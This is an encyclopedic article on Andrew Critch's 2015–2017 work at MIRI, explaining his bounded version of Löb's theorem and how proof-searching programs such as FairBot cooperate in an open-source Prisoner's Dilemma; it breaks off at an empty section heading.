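# Andrew Critch at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2015 to 2017

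## The problem Critch took up at MIRI in 2015

Andrew Critch, a mathematician, was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) from September 2015 to early 2017. MIRI is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that does mathematical research meant to make smarter-than-human AI turn out well for people. Critch's main result there is a version of Löb's theorem, a 1955 theorem of mathematical logic, for proofs of limited length. He used it to show that two computer programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in a game where standard game theory predicts that they will not. On his website, Critch describes his work in those years as "bounded computational reasoning and open-source game theory."

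Critch started at MIRI on 1 September 2015. He had a mathematics PhD from UC Berkeley, on applications of algebraic geometry to machine learning models, and he had been trading stocks by algorithm at Jane Street Capital. He had also cofounded the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. When MIRI (2015) announced his hiring, it had only four research fellows: its cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky, Benja Fallenstein, Patrick LaVictoire, and Jessica Taylor, who had arrived a month before Critch.

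That December, in a fundraising post for MIRI titled *MIRI needs funding to scale with other AI safety programs*, Critch (2015) explained why he thought the work mattered. A lot of money was now going into AI safety, including $10 million from Elon Musk, and he worried about how it would be spent, because most academics who apply for a grant have already decided what they want to study and fit their plans to the grant's description. If the new money paid for research that was going to happen anyway, AI safety could become a passing fad. He thought MIRI was almost alone in looking for problems that nobody had yet named. He put this down to a habit of red teaming, the security engineers' term for trying to break a proposed solution, whereas machine learning researchers were "still more in maker-mode than breaker-mode."

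Critch was also impressed by his colleagues. He described a five-hour meeting, started by Fallenstein, about which problems MIRI should prioritize, given how directly each bore on safety and how likely other researchers were to neglect it. He counted fewer than a dozen people in the world working full time on AI safety. An employee's fundraising appeal is weak evidence of how good MIRI was, but it shows what Critch valued. His first big project, which challenged a claim his new colleagues had treated as settled, fits those values.

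### The agent foundations programme

Agent foundations is MIRI's research programme on the mathematics of reasoning and decision-making that an aligned advanced AI would need. An aligned AI reliably pursues goals that are good for people. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out the programme. The paper first appeared in December 2014 as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. The title changed in July 2016 to help distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning, according to a later note on MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

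In an essay on its approach, MIRI (2015) described choosing problems by looking for whatever researchers could not solve "even if the challenge were far simpler." For example, nobody knew how to write a program whose only purpose was to fill the universe with diamond, even if it could run on a computer the size of Jupiter. This suggested that some basic concepts were missing. The essay's model was chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by searching the whole tree of possible games. No computer can carry out that search, but practical chess programs still rely on game trees and backtracking. MIRI therefore considered idealised agents with unlimited computing power worth studying, which helps explain the gap that Critch later found.

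Soares and Fallenstein listed six main problems:

- **Realistic world-models:** how an agent can learn about a world that contains the agent itself.
- **Decision theory:** what makes one available action better than another.
- **Logical uncertainty:** how to reason about mathematical facts that one has not had time to work out.
- **Vingean reflection:** how to reason about an agent smarter than oneself (the name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge).
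- **Corrigibility:** how to build a system that does not resist correction by its programmers.
- **Value learning:** how a system could learn what to value.

Self-reference arises most directly in Vingean reflection. A system that rewrites itself or builds a successor has to assess a program more capable than itself, whose every move it cannot work out in advance. In formal logic, it also cannot establish that the successor's reasoning is sound by arguing that the successor reasons as it does and that its own reasoning is sound. Gödel showed that a consistent proof system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, and building in this kind of self-trust leads to contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein called this difficulty the "Löbian obstacle."

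Their example for decision theory was a program playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against a perfect copy of itself. Standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed while varying the program's own move, and it recommends defecting. But the two programs must make the same move, so one of the outcomes being compared can never happen. It is also unclear what counts as a copy. The opponent might run the same algorithm in another programming language, or match the program's behaviour only 98% of the time. Critch's problem grew out of a recent result that Soares and Fallenstein thought was a promising lead, which showed that some programs that prove things about each other can cooperate in this game.

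### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose, separately, to cooperate or to defect. In the one-shot version they play once, so there is no later round in which to repay a betrayal. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, used these payoffs, with player 1's first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
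|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2. A player who defects gets 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defecting is better in both cases, so two players who each follow their own interest get 1 each when they could have had 2. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

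In an open-source game, each player submits a computer program that can read the other's source code before it acts. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, started from an observation he credits to John von Neumann, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. He considered a program that compares its own text with its opponent's, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 2. If only one does, the program defects and the other player gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, and Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium.

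The argument for defecting doesn't apply to these programs, because it assumes that the other player's move stays the same whatever one does. Tennenholtz also proved that in any game, programs of this kind can sustain any achievable set of payoffs that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. Economists already knew similar results for repeated games, where players can punish each other later, but with readable programs a single round is enough.

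The exact-copy program is brittle, though. If someone adds a comment to one of the two copies, the program still does the same thing, but the texts no longer match, so both programs defect. The same happens if one player writes in C++ and the other in Python. A programmer could add a list of acceptable opponents, but would have to think of each one beforehand. If both programs instead run their opponent's code to see what it does, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

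### Löb's theorem and FairBot

A more robust program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. FairBot is the simplest candidate. It searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. LaVictoire's post *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, on the forum LessWrong, traced the idea to a 2010 post there by a user called cousin_it. If the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

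Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is not obvious. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and neither has code for going first, so it looks as though both searches must fail and both programs defect. Critch wrote that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen try to predict the outcome without hints, himself included, got it wrong at first.

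The reason is Löb's theorem. Take a proof system such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Sentences and proofs can serve as numbers under a suitable code, so the system can express claims about its own proofs. Write □P for "P is provable in this system." Löb's theorem is then:

*If the system proves □P → P, then the system proves P.*

By Löb's theorem, a system that proves only truths can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it already proves P, so it cannot prove in general that what it proves is true. This is surprising, because the statement seems like the least one could claim for a decent proof system. For example, let P be the sentence that a particular computer program runs forever. Suppose the program in fact stops after an enormous number of steps, though nobody knows this, so P is false. If the system could prove "if P is provable, then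 P is true", it would also prove P, and so would prove something false.

For FairBot this restriction turns into a tool. Let P now be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot." The argument has three steps:

1. If a proof of P exists, FairBot's search finds it, and FairBot cooperates. So □P → P.
2. Step 1 uses nothing except FairBot's code, so the system itself can prove □P → P.
3. By Löb's theorem the system proves P. The search finds that proof, and FairBot cooperates.

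No mirror-image argument shows mutual defection. A proof that the opponent defects has no effect on what FairBot does. FairBot defects only when its search for a proof of cooperation fails, and the system cannot prove that an unlimited search will fail. To do so, it would have to prove that its own axioms are consistent, since a contradiction would make every statement provable, including that the opponent cooperates.

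In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) credited this result to Vladimir Slepnev and built a wider theory around it. They defined modal agents, idealised players whose move depends only on what can be proved about how the opponent moves against the agent itself and against certain simpler agents. The unlimited form of FairBot is a modal agent. They considered it a weakness that FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, when FairBot could safely defect and get 3 points.

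Their improved agent, PrudentBot, cooperates if it finds proofs that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. For the second proof, it uses a slightly stronger system, Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot is unexploitable, cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

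How two modal agents treat each other depends only on the logical formulas that define them, so adding a comment to the code or changing the programming language makes no difference. The formulas are also easy to work with. Two members of the group wrote a program that computes the outcome of a match without searching through proofs.

### What the 2014 paper left open

No one can run a modal agent, because its move depends on whether a proof of any length exists, and no algorithm can decide that for arbitrary sentences. A real program has to stop searching at some point. Barasz and colleagues acknowledged this and called their switch from programs to logical formulas a "bait-and-switch." They justified it by saying that versions of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs "are well-known among logicians," and they left building runnable agents to the interested reader. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and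 colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, gave the same assurance about agents that consult an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a sentence is provable. Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and LaVictoire, three of the four fellows Critch joined in 2015, co-wrote both papers.

Critch set out his doubts in a series of blog posts about a program he devised, called IndignationBot. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 1* defines it as a program that searches for a proof of the sentence "if IndignationBot cooperates, its opponent defects." It defects if it finds a proof and cooperates otherwise. It seems obvious that IndignationBot should cooperate against CooperateBot.

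Critch went on to show in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 2* that IndignationBot defects. Let Q be the sentence "IndignationBot defects." In standard logic, an if-then sentence is true whenever its first half is false. So if the system proves Q, it also proves "if IndignationBot cooperates, its opponent defects," and proving that sentence makes IndignationBot defect. Hence □Q → Q, and by Löb's theorem the system proves Q. The argument doesn't depend on the opponent, so IndignationBot defects against everyone.

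Critch worried that an AI able to reason about its own source code could behave as strangely as these few lines of code, which look certain to cooperate but do the opposite. But this result assumed agents with no limit on their proofs. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, Critch called that his biggest complaint about the 2014 paper: its agents "are not actually algorithms." Infinite things often have properties that finite things lack. For example, only an infinite set can be matched one for one with a smaller part of itself. Perhaps only an infinite reasoner could contain a complete enough model of itself for Löb's theorem to apply. If so, neither the cooperation nor the strange behaviour would carry over to real machines.

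The ordinary version of Löb's theorem does not show whether a FairBot with a limited proof search cooperates with its twin. Take a FairBot that examines only proofs of up to 10^100 characters, and let P again be the sentence that it cooperates with its twin. Its code guarantees that P is true if P has a proof within that limit. Löb's theorem requires a stronger premise, that P is true if it has a proof of any length. The code doesn't guarantee this, because the search would never reach a longer proof. The program must eventually stop, so a full record of its run would show what it does, but that record would have to cover the search through every candidate proof and would be far too long for the program to find.

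Several people told Critch they expected the bounded versions to work. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, he replied that he "had never seen a satisfactory proof of the claim" and was a little suspicious. He wrote that people sometimes haven't written up a proof because it is hard to do, and that it may be hard because the claim is false.

His colleagues had some grounds for their confidence. The logician Pavel Pudlák had studied finite versions of consistency statements, and LessWrong had posts in the same vein. Critch thought he could probably have cited Pudlák and had a fairly quick proof, except that a limited FairBot has its limit written into its code. The sentence "this FairBot cooperates with its twin" therefore contains the number that caps the length of its own proof, and raising the cap to allow a longer proof changes the sentence that needs proving. Apart from learning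 the basics of the field, most of his work went into getting around this problem. He needed a theorem that covered a whole family of sentences at once, with one sentence for each limit.

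## The bounded version of Löb's theorem, 2016

Critch posted the first version of his theorem online on 12 February 2016. He wrote that he looked for it largely because Paul Christiano, who had co-written the 2014 paper on modal agents, believed such a result should exist. The theorem is about a family of sentences p(1), p(2), p(3) and so on, such as "a FairBot with limit k cooperates with its twin" for each k.

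Write □(n, P) for "P has a proof of at most n characters." Critch called his result the Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem, or bounded Löb theorem for short:

*Suppose the system proves that, for every k, □(f(k), p(k)) → p(k). If f grows fast enough, then for some threshold K the system proves that p(k) holds for every k greater than K.*

The function f sets the maximum number of characters allowed in a proof of p(k). Suppose the system can prove, for all k at once, that a proof of p(k) within this limit would guarantee p(k). Then it can prove p(k) outright for all large k. The ordinary version of Löb's theorem is the case where p is the same sentence for every k. MIRI pointed out in its announcement, *New paper on bounded Löb and robust cooperation of bounded agents* (2016), that the result therefore also generalises Gödel's theorem about consistency.

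The parameter k is essential because, with a single fixed limit, the system could prove the premise for any sentence, true or false. Take any sentence P and a limit of 1,000 characters. Only finitely many strings are that short, so the system can check them all. If one of them proves P, then the system proves P, and "if P has a proof within 1,000 characters, then P" follows. If none does, the system can prove that, and the same if-then sentence follows because its first half is false.

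Checking every string takes longer as the limit grows, though. Pudlák had found much shorter proofs of one sentence of this kind, that no contradiction has a proof of up to n characters. Their length is at most polynomial in n, but it still grows with n. Critch's premise requires a single proof of fixed length that covers every k, and FairBot's code provides one.

### Counting characters

Critch measured proof length in characters rather than lines, because a three-line proof is not short if its first line is too long for any computer to store. He referred readers to a 1998 survey by Pudlák for the analysis of proof length in characters. The journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019), also cites Pudlák's 1986 paper on finite consistency statements.

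The length of a proof also depends on how the system writes numbers. Peano Arithmetic traditionally writes 5 as SSSSS0, where S means "the successor of", so writing 10^100 takes more than 10^100 characters. If a FairBot could search only proofs of up to 10^100 characters, none of those proofs could write out that limit. In binary, the same number has 333 digits. Critch therefore assumed a system that uses binary, where writing k takes about lg k characters (lg is the logarithm to base 2). He also let proofs define abbreviations, so that a long number has to be written out only once.

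The proof relies on three rules about length:

- **Combining proofs.** If "P → Q" has a proof of a characters and P has a proof of b characters, then Q has a proof of a + b + c characters, where c is a constant.
- **Specialising a general proof.** If a proof of N characters shows that something holds for every k, then a proof of at most 2N + C + lg k characters shows it for one particular k, where C is another constant. When N is fixed, only the lg k part grows.
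- **Proving that a proof exists.** If P has a proof of n characters, then "P has a proof of at most n characters" has a proof of at most E(n) characters. E is the proof expansion function.

Critch did not calculate E for any actual system. He argued that it should be roughly proportional to n, because if each line of a proof records which earlier lines it uses, checking the proof only requires comparing strings. Critch, Dennis and Russell later assumed this in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022).

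"Fast enough" means that, for every constant c, f(k) eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of E(c · lg k). If E is proportional to n, then f only has to outgrow every multiple of lg k, which f(k) = k does. This f would also suffice for a much faster-growing E. If E(n) were n cubed, for example, E(lg k) would be only about 37 million when k is 10^100.

### The proof

The proof needs a sentence that refers to itself. The standard tool for building one is the diagonal lemma, which Critch extended to formulas with a parameter. For any statement G(n, k) about a formula's code number n and a number k, the extended lemma gives a formula ψ(k) that is equivalent to G(n, k) when n is the code number of ψ.

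To build it, let e be the function that takes the code number of a formula with two slots, puts that number in the formula's first slot, and returns the code number of the result. Define β(n, k) as G(e(n), k), and let b be the code number of β. Let ψ(k) be β(b, k). By definition this is G(e(b), k), and e(b) is the code number of ψ.

Critch used this to get a formula for which the system proves, for every k:

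ψ(k) ↔ ( □(g(k), ψ(k)) → p(k) )

The statement ψ(k) is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof within g(k) characters, then p(k)," where the limit g is smaller than f. The theorem's proof also needs a limit h between them, so that g(k) far exceeds lg k, h(k) far exceeds E(g(k)), and f(k) far exceeds h(k). Critch suggested the geometric means g(k) = √(lg k · E⁻¹(f(k))) and h(k) = √(f(k) · E(g(k))), rounded down.

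The rest of the argument can be written out inside the system:

1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof within g(k) characters.
2. Specialise the equivalence above to k and combine it with that proof. The result is a proof of "□(g(k), ψ(k)) → p(k)" that is longer than g(k) by only a multiple of lg k.
3. By the expansion rule, "ψ(k) has a proof within g(k) characters" has a proof of at most E(g(k)) characters, which is less than h(k).
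4. Combining the proofs from steps 2 and 3 gives a proof of p(k). Its length is at most g(k) + h(k) plus a multiple of lg k, which is less than f(k) when k is large.
5. By the premise of the theorem, a proof of p(k) within f(k) characters guarantees p(k). So p(k) holds.
6. Steps 1 to 5 show that if ψ(k) has a proof within g(k) characters, then p(k). But this is equivalent to ψ(k) itself. So the system has proved ψ(k) for all large k, in a single proof of some fixed length N.
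7. Specialising that proof to k takes at most 2N + C + lg k characters, which is less than g(k) when k is large. So ψ(k) really does have a proof within g(k) characters, as step 1 supposed, and p(k) follows.

This is the usual proof of Löb's theorem with a budget attached to every claim that something is provable. For example, take k = 10^100 and f(k) = k, and for simplicity let E(n) = n:

| Budget | What has to fit within it | Characters |
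|---|---|---|
| lg k | The number k, written out | About 332 |
| g(k) | A proof of ψ(k) | About 1.8 × 10^51 |
| h(k) | A proof that ψ(k) has a proof within g(k) characters | About 4.3 × 10^75 |
| f(k) | A proof of p(k) | 10^100 |

The proof of p(k) in step 4 needs about g(k) + h(k) characters, which is about 4.3 × 10^75 and far below 10^100. The proof of ψ(k) in step 7 needs a few hundred characters, far below g(k). These figures ignore the constants c, C and N, and a real expansion function would be larger than E(n) = n. But with the same g and h, the proofs would still fit if N were as large as 10^50, or if E multiplied lengths by 10^24.

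### FairBot against its copy

Let p(k) be "a FairBot with limit k cooperates with its twin." If p(k) has a proof within k characters, the search finds it and FairBot cooperates. This follows from the code in the same way for every k, so the system can prove it for all k at once, which is the premise of the theorem with f(k) = k. For every k above some threshold K, the system therefore proves that the two FairBots cooperate, and they do if the system proves only truths. The search succeeds because the proof for a particular k takes a fixed number of characters plus about lg k, which is less than k when k is large.

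The proof that uses ψ relies on only one fact about the programs: if a short enough proof of cooperation exists, they will find it and cooperate. It doesn't have to trace each search in turn, because ψ(k) refers to itself, and that one finite sentence replaces the endless regress most people expect. They expect a regress because a proof that the twin cooperates seems to need a proof that the twin finds a proof that FairBot cooperates, and so on, with each layer adding characters until no finite limit is enough.

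Critch and colleagues described two other arguments that fail. The first works down to smaller limits, as one might in a repeated game. It fails because a FairBot with limit k checks what a program with the same limit will do, so the argument never reaches a smaller case. The second concludes that cooperation and defection are both possible, since each looks self-consistent, but the programs are deterministic and always halt, so only one can be the answer.

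Critch said that everyone he asked got the answer wrong at first, but he counted as wrong those who guessed cooperation for a bad reason, such as "it would be better to cooperate, so they will." According to the 2022 paper, about 95% of roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty at several talks predicted defection after five minutes of discussion. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that the result surprises experts too.

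The theorem also answered Critch's question about IndignationBot, the program that defects if it finds a proof of "if IndignationBot cooperates, its opponent defects." Any proof that IndignationBot defects can be turned into a proof of this sentence by adding a few characters. So when k is large, a proof of its defection within k/2 characters is enough to make it defect. The theorem therefore applies with f(k) = k/2, so IndignationBot defects even against CooperateBot. In his blog post on the result, Critch concluded that "infinite computational resources are not to blame for the weirdness."

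This is easy to get wrong, even for Critch. The 2022 paper includes the same program as DIMCID and gives mutual cooperation as its outcome against CooperateBot. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues used Löb's theorem to refute that answer in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026).

### Stevens's objection

Patrick Stevens, in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem* (24 July 2016), questioned whether the theorem applies to real programs. He accepted that the theorem and its proof might be correct, but he was worried about the threshold K. The axioms of Peano Arithmetic are true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but they are also true of non-standard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. No axioms of this kind can rule out such models. Stevens argued that if FairBot were reasoning about a non-standard model,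 K might be one of the extra numbers. The theorem would then guarantee cooperation only for infinitely large limits, which no real program has.

The objection fails because K is fixed outside the system. Duclaux and colleagues distinguish the proof system that programs search from the metatheory, the ordinary mathematics in which people reason about that system. The statement "There is a threshold K" belongs to the metatheory. K is an ordinary number with finitely many digits, and those digits appear in the sentence that the system then proves. FairBot does not need to identify a particular model of the axioms, because it goes through finite strings of characters and checks whether each one is a proof. Anything it proves is true in every model of the axioms, including the ordinary numbers.

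Even if the system had proved only that some threshold exists, without giving its digits, there would still have to be a threshold among the ordinary numbers, provided that everything the system proves is true of them.

The proof has a gap in steps 3, 4 and 7, which use inequalities such as "g(k) + h(k) plus a multiple of lg k is less than f(k)." Critch's condition on f makes these inequalities true for all large k, but the argument runs inside the system, so the system must be able to prove them. Critch states the theorem for any computable f that grows fast enough. For such an f, the system can compute each value separately, but it may not be able to prove that the inequalities hold for all large k.

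An example shows that this matters. Let p(k) be "no string of up to k characters proves a contradiction," and let f(k) be k if p(k) is true and 0 if it is false. If the system is consistent, f(k) is always k, which grows fast enough. The system can also prove the premise. The premise holds trivially when p(k) is true, and it holds when p(k) is false because f(k) is then 0 and no proof has 0 characters. The theorem would then imply that the system proves p(k) for all large k, and so proves its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

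So the theorem needs an extra assumption, that the system can prove the growth inequalities. Non-standard numbers matter here because a system can prove an inequality for all k only if it also holds for every non-standard k. But the result that FairBot cooperates still holds, because with f(k) = k and E proportional to n, the inequalities are elementary facts about logarithms and square roots that Peano Arithmetic can prove.

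Stevens was responding to the fourth version of the preprint, from April 2016. Critch posted a fifth on 24 August, a month after Stevens objected. The fifth version states the theorem with K outside the system, as in the formula Stevens quoted, and uses the growth inequalities without the extra assumption.

Critch did not work out how large K is. K depends on the constants and the expansion function, which depend on the details of the proof system. The 2022 paper includes a question for readers about what happens when two programs much like FairBot play each other with a limit of 10^12 characters, but the theorem used to answer it holds only "for k large."

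## Cooperation between different programs, and what later work made of it

Two FairBots with the same limit are nearly as alike as the identical programs that Tennenholtz studied. Critch's 2016 paper has a second theorem, for programs that may have little code in common. Critch started from one property of FairBot: a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates is sufficient to make it cooperate too. He called programs with this property G-fair. Let A(k) be a program with a parameter k, and let G be an increasing function. A is G-fair if the proof system proves, for every k and every opponent:

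*If "the opponent cooperates with A(k)" has a proof within k + G(length of the opponent's code) characters, then A(k) cooperates with the opponent.*

The theorem is then:

*Let A and B be G-fair. If G grows fast enough, then for some threshold, A(m) and B(n) cooperate with each other whenever m and n are both above it.*

The two programs can use different programming languages and different parameters. G-fairness also doesn't specify what an agent does when it finds no proof, so CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, is G-fair.

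### Why the budget depends on the opponent

Suppose a FairBot with a flat limit of 1,000 characters meets a FairBot whose limit is 2^2000. The second program's code includes that number, which has 2,001 binary digits. A proof that the second program cooperates would have to specify that program, and the number alone would exceed the first program's limit, so the first program defects. The second then finds no proof of cooperation and defects as well.

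Raising the limit above 1,000 would not solve the problem, because for any limit, some opponent has a parameter too long to write within it. If the limits don't depend on the length of the opponent's code, no threshold works for all m and n. The extra term G raises the limit for opponents with longer code, so that a proof has room to refer to that code. If the proof expansion function is proportional to proof length, G only has to grow faster than every fixed multiple of the code's length, as the square of the length does.

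The bounded Löb theorem handles one parameter, and this result has two. To get around that, Critch used an "eventual cooperation" predicate. Let p(k) be "A(m) and B(n) cooperate with each other for all m and n greater than k." The argument runs inside the proof system:

1. Let f(k) be k/8, or 0 for small k, where the estimates below could fail. Suppose p(k) has a proof within f(k) characters.
2. Take any m and n greater than k. Specialising the proof to these two numbers gives a proof that B(n) cooperates with A(m). It takes at most k/2 characters plus a multiple of lg m and a multiple of lg n.
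3. The budget of A(m) is m + G(length of B(n)'s code). The m covers k/2 and the multiple of lg m. B(n)'s code contains the number n, so it has at least about lg n characters, and G covers the rest. A is G-fair, so A(m) cooperates.
4. The same argument with the roles swapped shows that B(n) cooperates. So p(k) holds.
5. A proof of p(k) within f(k) characters therefore guarantees p(k). By the bounded Löb theorem, p(k) holds for every k above some K, which gives the threshold.

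### What makes FairBot unexploitable

FairBot cooperates only after it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, so a defector can exploit it only if its proof system proves something false. Barasz and colleagues ruled this out by assuming that Peano Arithmetic is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. For real programs, assuming consistency is enough. If an opponent halts and defects, the record of its run is a proof that it defects, so a consistent system cannot also prove that it cooperates.

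If FairBot's proof system were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, and a FairBot with a large enough limit would cooperate with DefectBot. By Gödel's theorem, FairBot cannot use that system to rule this out.

Two FairBots above the threshold also form a program equilibrium. Suppose one player submits a different program. If FairBot cooperates with it, that program must be cooperating too, and the player gets 2, as before. If FairBot defects, the player gets at most 1. Some other G-fair agents, such as CooperateBot, lack this protection.

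### The argument against causal decision theory

Causal decision theory judges an action by what it causes. Critch argued that it is inadequate for programs that reason about each other's code, because the benefit of cooperating comes before the program acts. FairBot gains when its opponent reads its code, predicts that it will cooperate, and cooperates in turn. The opponent makes that prediction before FairBot outputs its move, so the move cannot cause the benefit. By then, cooperating earns FairBot one point less than defecting would, yet two FairBots still score higher than two programs that always defect.

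A causal decision theorist can reply that the programmer makes the real decision, since FairBot follows a fixed rule and doesn't weigh consequences. Submitting FairBot causes the opponent to find a proof and cooperate, while submitting DefectBot causes it to defect. Causal decision theory therefore recommends submitting FairBot, just as it can recommend signing a binding contract.

This reply works well for Critch's programs. It works less well for an agent that is already running when it decides what to do, and whose opponent has already read its code. Under causal decision theory, that agent should defect, and an opponent that can foresee this will defect too. Causal decision theorists can say that the agent chooses correctly and does badly because of how it was built, while critics think a good theory of choice shouldn't leave its followers worse off. Critch's theorem doesn't settle that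 dispute, but it gives agents that follow causal decision theory a reason to commit to a strategy before anyone reads their code.

### Search time and easy targets

A short proof can still take far too long to find. An alphabet of 64 symbols allows 64^100, or about 4 × 10^180, strings of 100 characters. A FairBot that checks strings in alphabetical order could never get through them, and 100 characters is very short for a formal proof.

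Critch and colleagues replied that the order of the search makes no difference to the theorem. If each program tries the proof of mutual cooperation first, both finish in a fraction of a second. But someone has to supply that proof, and its details depend on how the opponent is written. The more kinds of opponent a program should recognise, the more searching it has to do. FairBot is also slow to defect, because it has to exhaust its search budget first. Critch and colleagues conjectured that two FairBots with a smarter search could cooperate on an ordinary retail computer, and listed building such programs as an open problem.

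FairBot also passes up easy points by cooperating with CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues thought this was a serious fault. They compared CooperateBot to a cold virus that could mutate to make its host much sicker, but doesn't. Nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by infecting their friends. Still, no program does best against every opponent, because an opponent can be written to reward or punish any behavior. Barasz and colleagues gave the example of TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot.

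### The 2021 correction

In April 2021, Barasz and colleagues corrected the 2014 paper's claim about programs with limited proof searches, updating the paper "to indicate that bounded analogues of these results have yet to be proved."

This is too strong if taken literally. Critch had proved the bounded version of the paper's best-known result, that FairBot cooperates with itself, five years earlier. But the 2014 paper covers much more than FairBot. It gives a general method for working out what any two modal agents do, including when an agent defects because it finds no proof. Critch's theorem covers only G-fair agents, which excludes PrudentBot because it also requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Critch and colleagues agreed in 2022 that his results went only "some of the way" towards a bounded version of the whole theory.

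They listed a bounded PrudentBot as another open problem, though they thought existing methods might be enough. Those methods do seem to be enough for two copies with the same limit k. PrudentBot's second search can assume that the first system is consistent. From that assumption, one short proof shows for every k that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. If it cooperated, the first system would have proved that DefectBot cooperates, which is false and would make that system inconsistent. So the second search succeeds when k is large. Only FairBot's condition remains, and the bounded Löb theorem then gives mutual cooperation.

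Matches that depend on a failed search are harder, because a program may need a short proof that its opponent's search will fail, and the bounded Löb theorem doesn't provide one.

### From the journal version to institutions

The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the paper online in April 2019. Its new title gave equal prominence to the cooperation result, described as "a robust cooperation criterion for open-source game theory." Critch still listed MIRI as his affiliation, although he had moved to UC Berkeley by then.

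The 2022 paper by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell relies on the theorem most directly. It renames FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation," and compares it with CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. CUPOD seems the nicer of the two, since it cooperates by default and never defects against a program that cooperates.

But two CUPODs defect against each other. Let p(k) be "CUPOD with limit k defects against a copy of itself." A proof of p(k) within k characters makes CUPOD defect, so the bounded Löb theorem implies mutual defection here, just as it implied mutual cooperation for FairBot.

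Critch and colleagues also showed that programs can still cooperate when their choices are somewhat random. They considered a FairBot that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q itself. When two of these FairBots play each other, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 98% when q is 99%.

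They suggested that human institutions might work similarly. Two organisations could inspect each other's rules and culture, then sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate. If each tends to cooperate when it expects the other to, the statement could be self-fulfilling, even without enforcement. An organisation that cooperates only because it can't predict its partner should therefore change its policies before it lets others inspect them. This is an analogy, and nobody has tested it. The theorem requires agents that can reason about their own reasoning and the resources it uses, which organisations do loosely at best.

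One problem they left open was the match between DUPOC and CUPOD, in which they conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved the outcome of every match in a library of eight programs that includes versions of both. They wrote some of the proofs by hand, generated the rest with an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude models, and checked them in Lean, a proof-checking language.

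### Payor's lemma

Critch later found a way to prove cooperation without Löb's theorem. His 2023 post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* uses a lemma by James Payor:

*If the system proves □(□x → x) → x, then the system proves x.*

The proof is short:

1. By basic logic, x → (□x → x).
2. So any proof of x extends to a proof of □x → x. In symbols, □x → □(□x → x).
3. Combining this with the lemma's assumption gives □x → x.
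4. The system has now proved □x → x, so it also proves □(□x → x).
5. By the assumption again, x.

Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates." *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* reads □x → x as "the group is trustworthy," meaning that if it provably cooperates, then it does cooperate. If every member cooperates whenever the group is provably trustworthy, the lemma's assumption holds and everyone cooperates, whatever the group's size. The proof needs no specially built sentence like the ψ in Critch's theorem, and Critch estimated that it is about three times as efficient.

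For idealised agents, the new rule amounts to the old one, because Löb's theorem makes □(□x → x) equivalent to □x. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* presented a two-player "Payorian FairBot" as an alternative to FairBot. In July 2026 the same author published a follow-up titled *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*.

A bounded version of Payor's argument should need a shorter proof than Critch's, which matters for real programs. Step 4 applies the expansion rule only to a proof that the system already has, while Critch's proof must also apply it to a hypothetical proof of up to g(k) characters.

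*Comparing Payor & Löb* raises another possible advantage of Payor's lemma. The lemma looks easier to adapt to agents that reason with probabilities, while cooperation through Löb's theorem can depend on exactly how strong each agent's proof system is. PrudentBot, for example, stops cooperating with itself if it uses the same system for both searches. But Barasz and colleagues noted that two FairBots can cooperate even when their proof systems contradict each other, provided that the systems share a suitable core.

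### Simulation instead of proof

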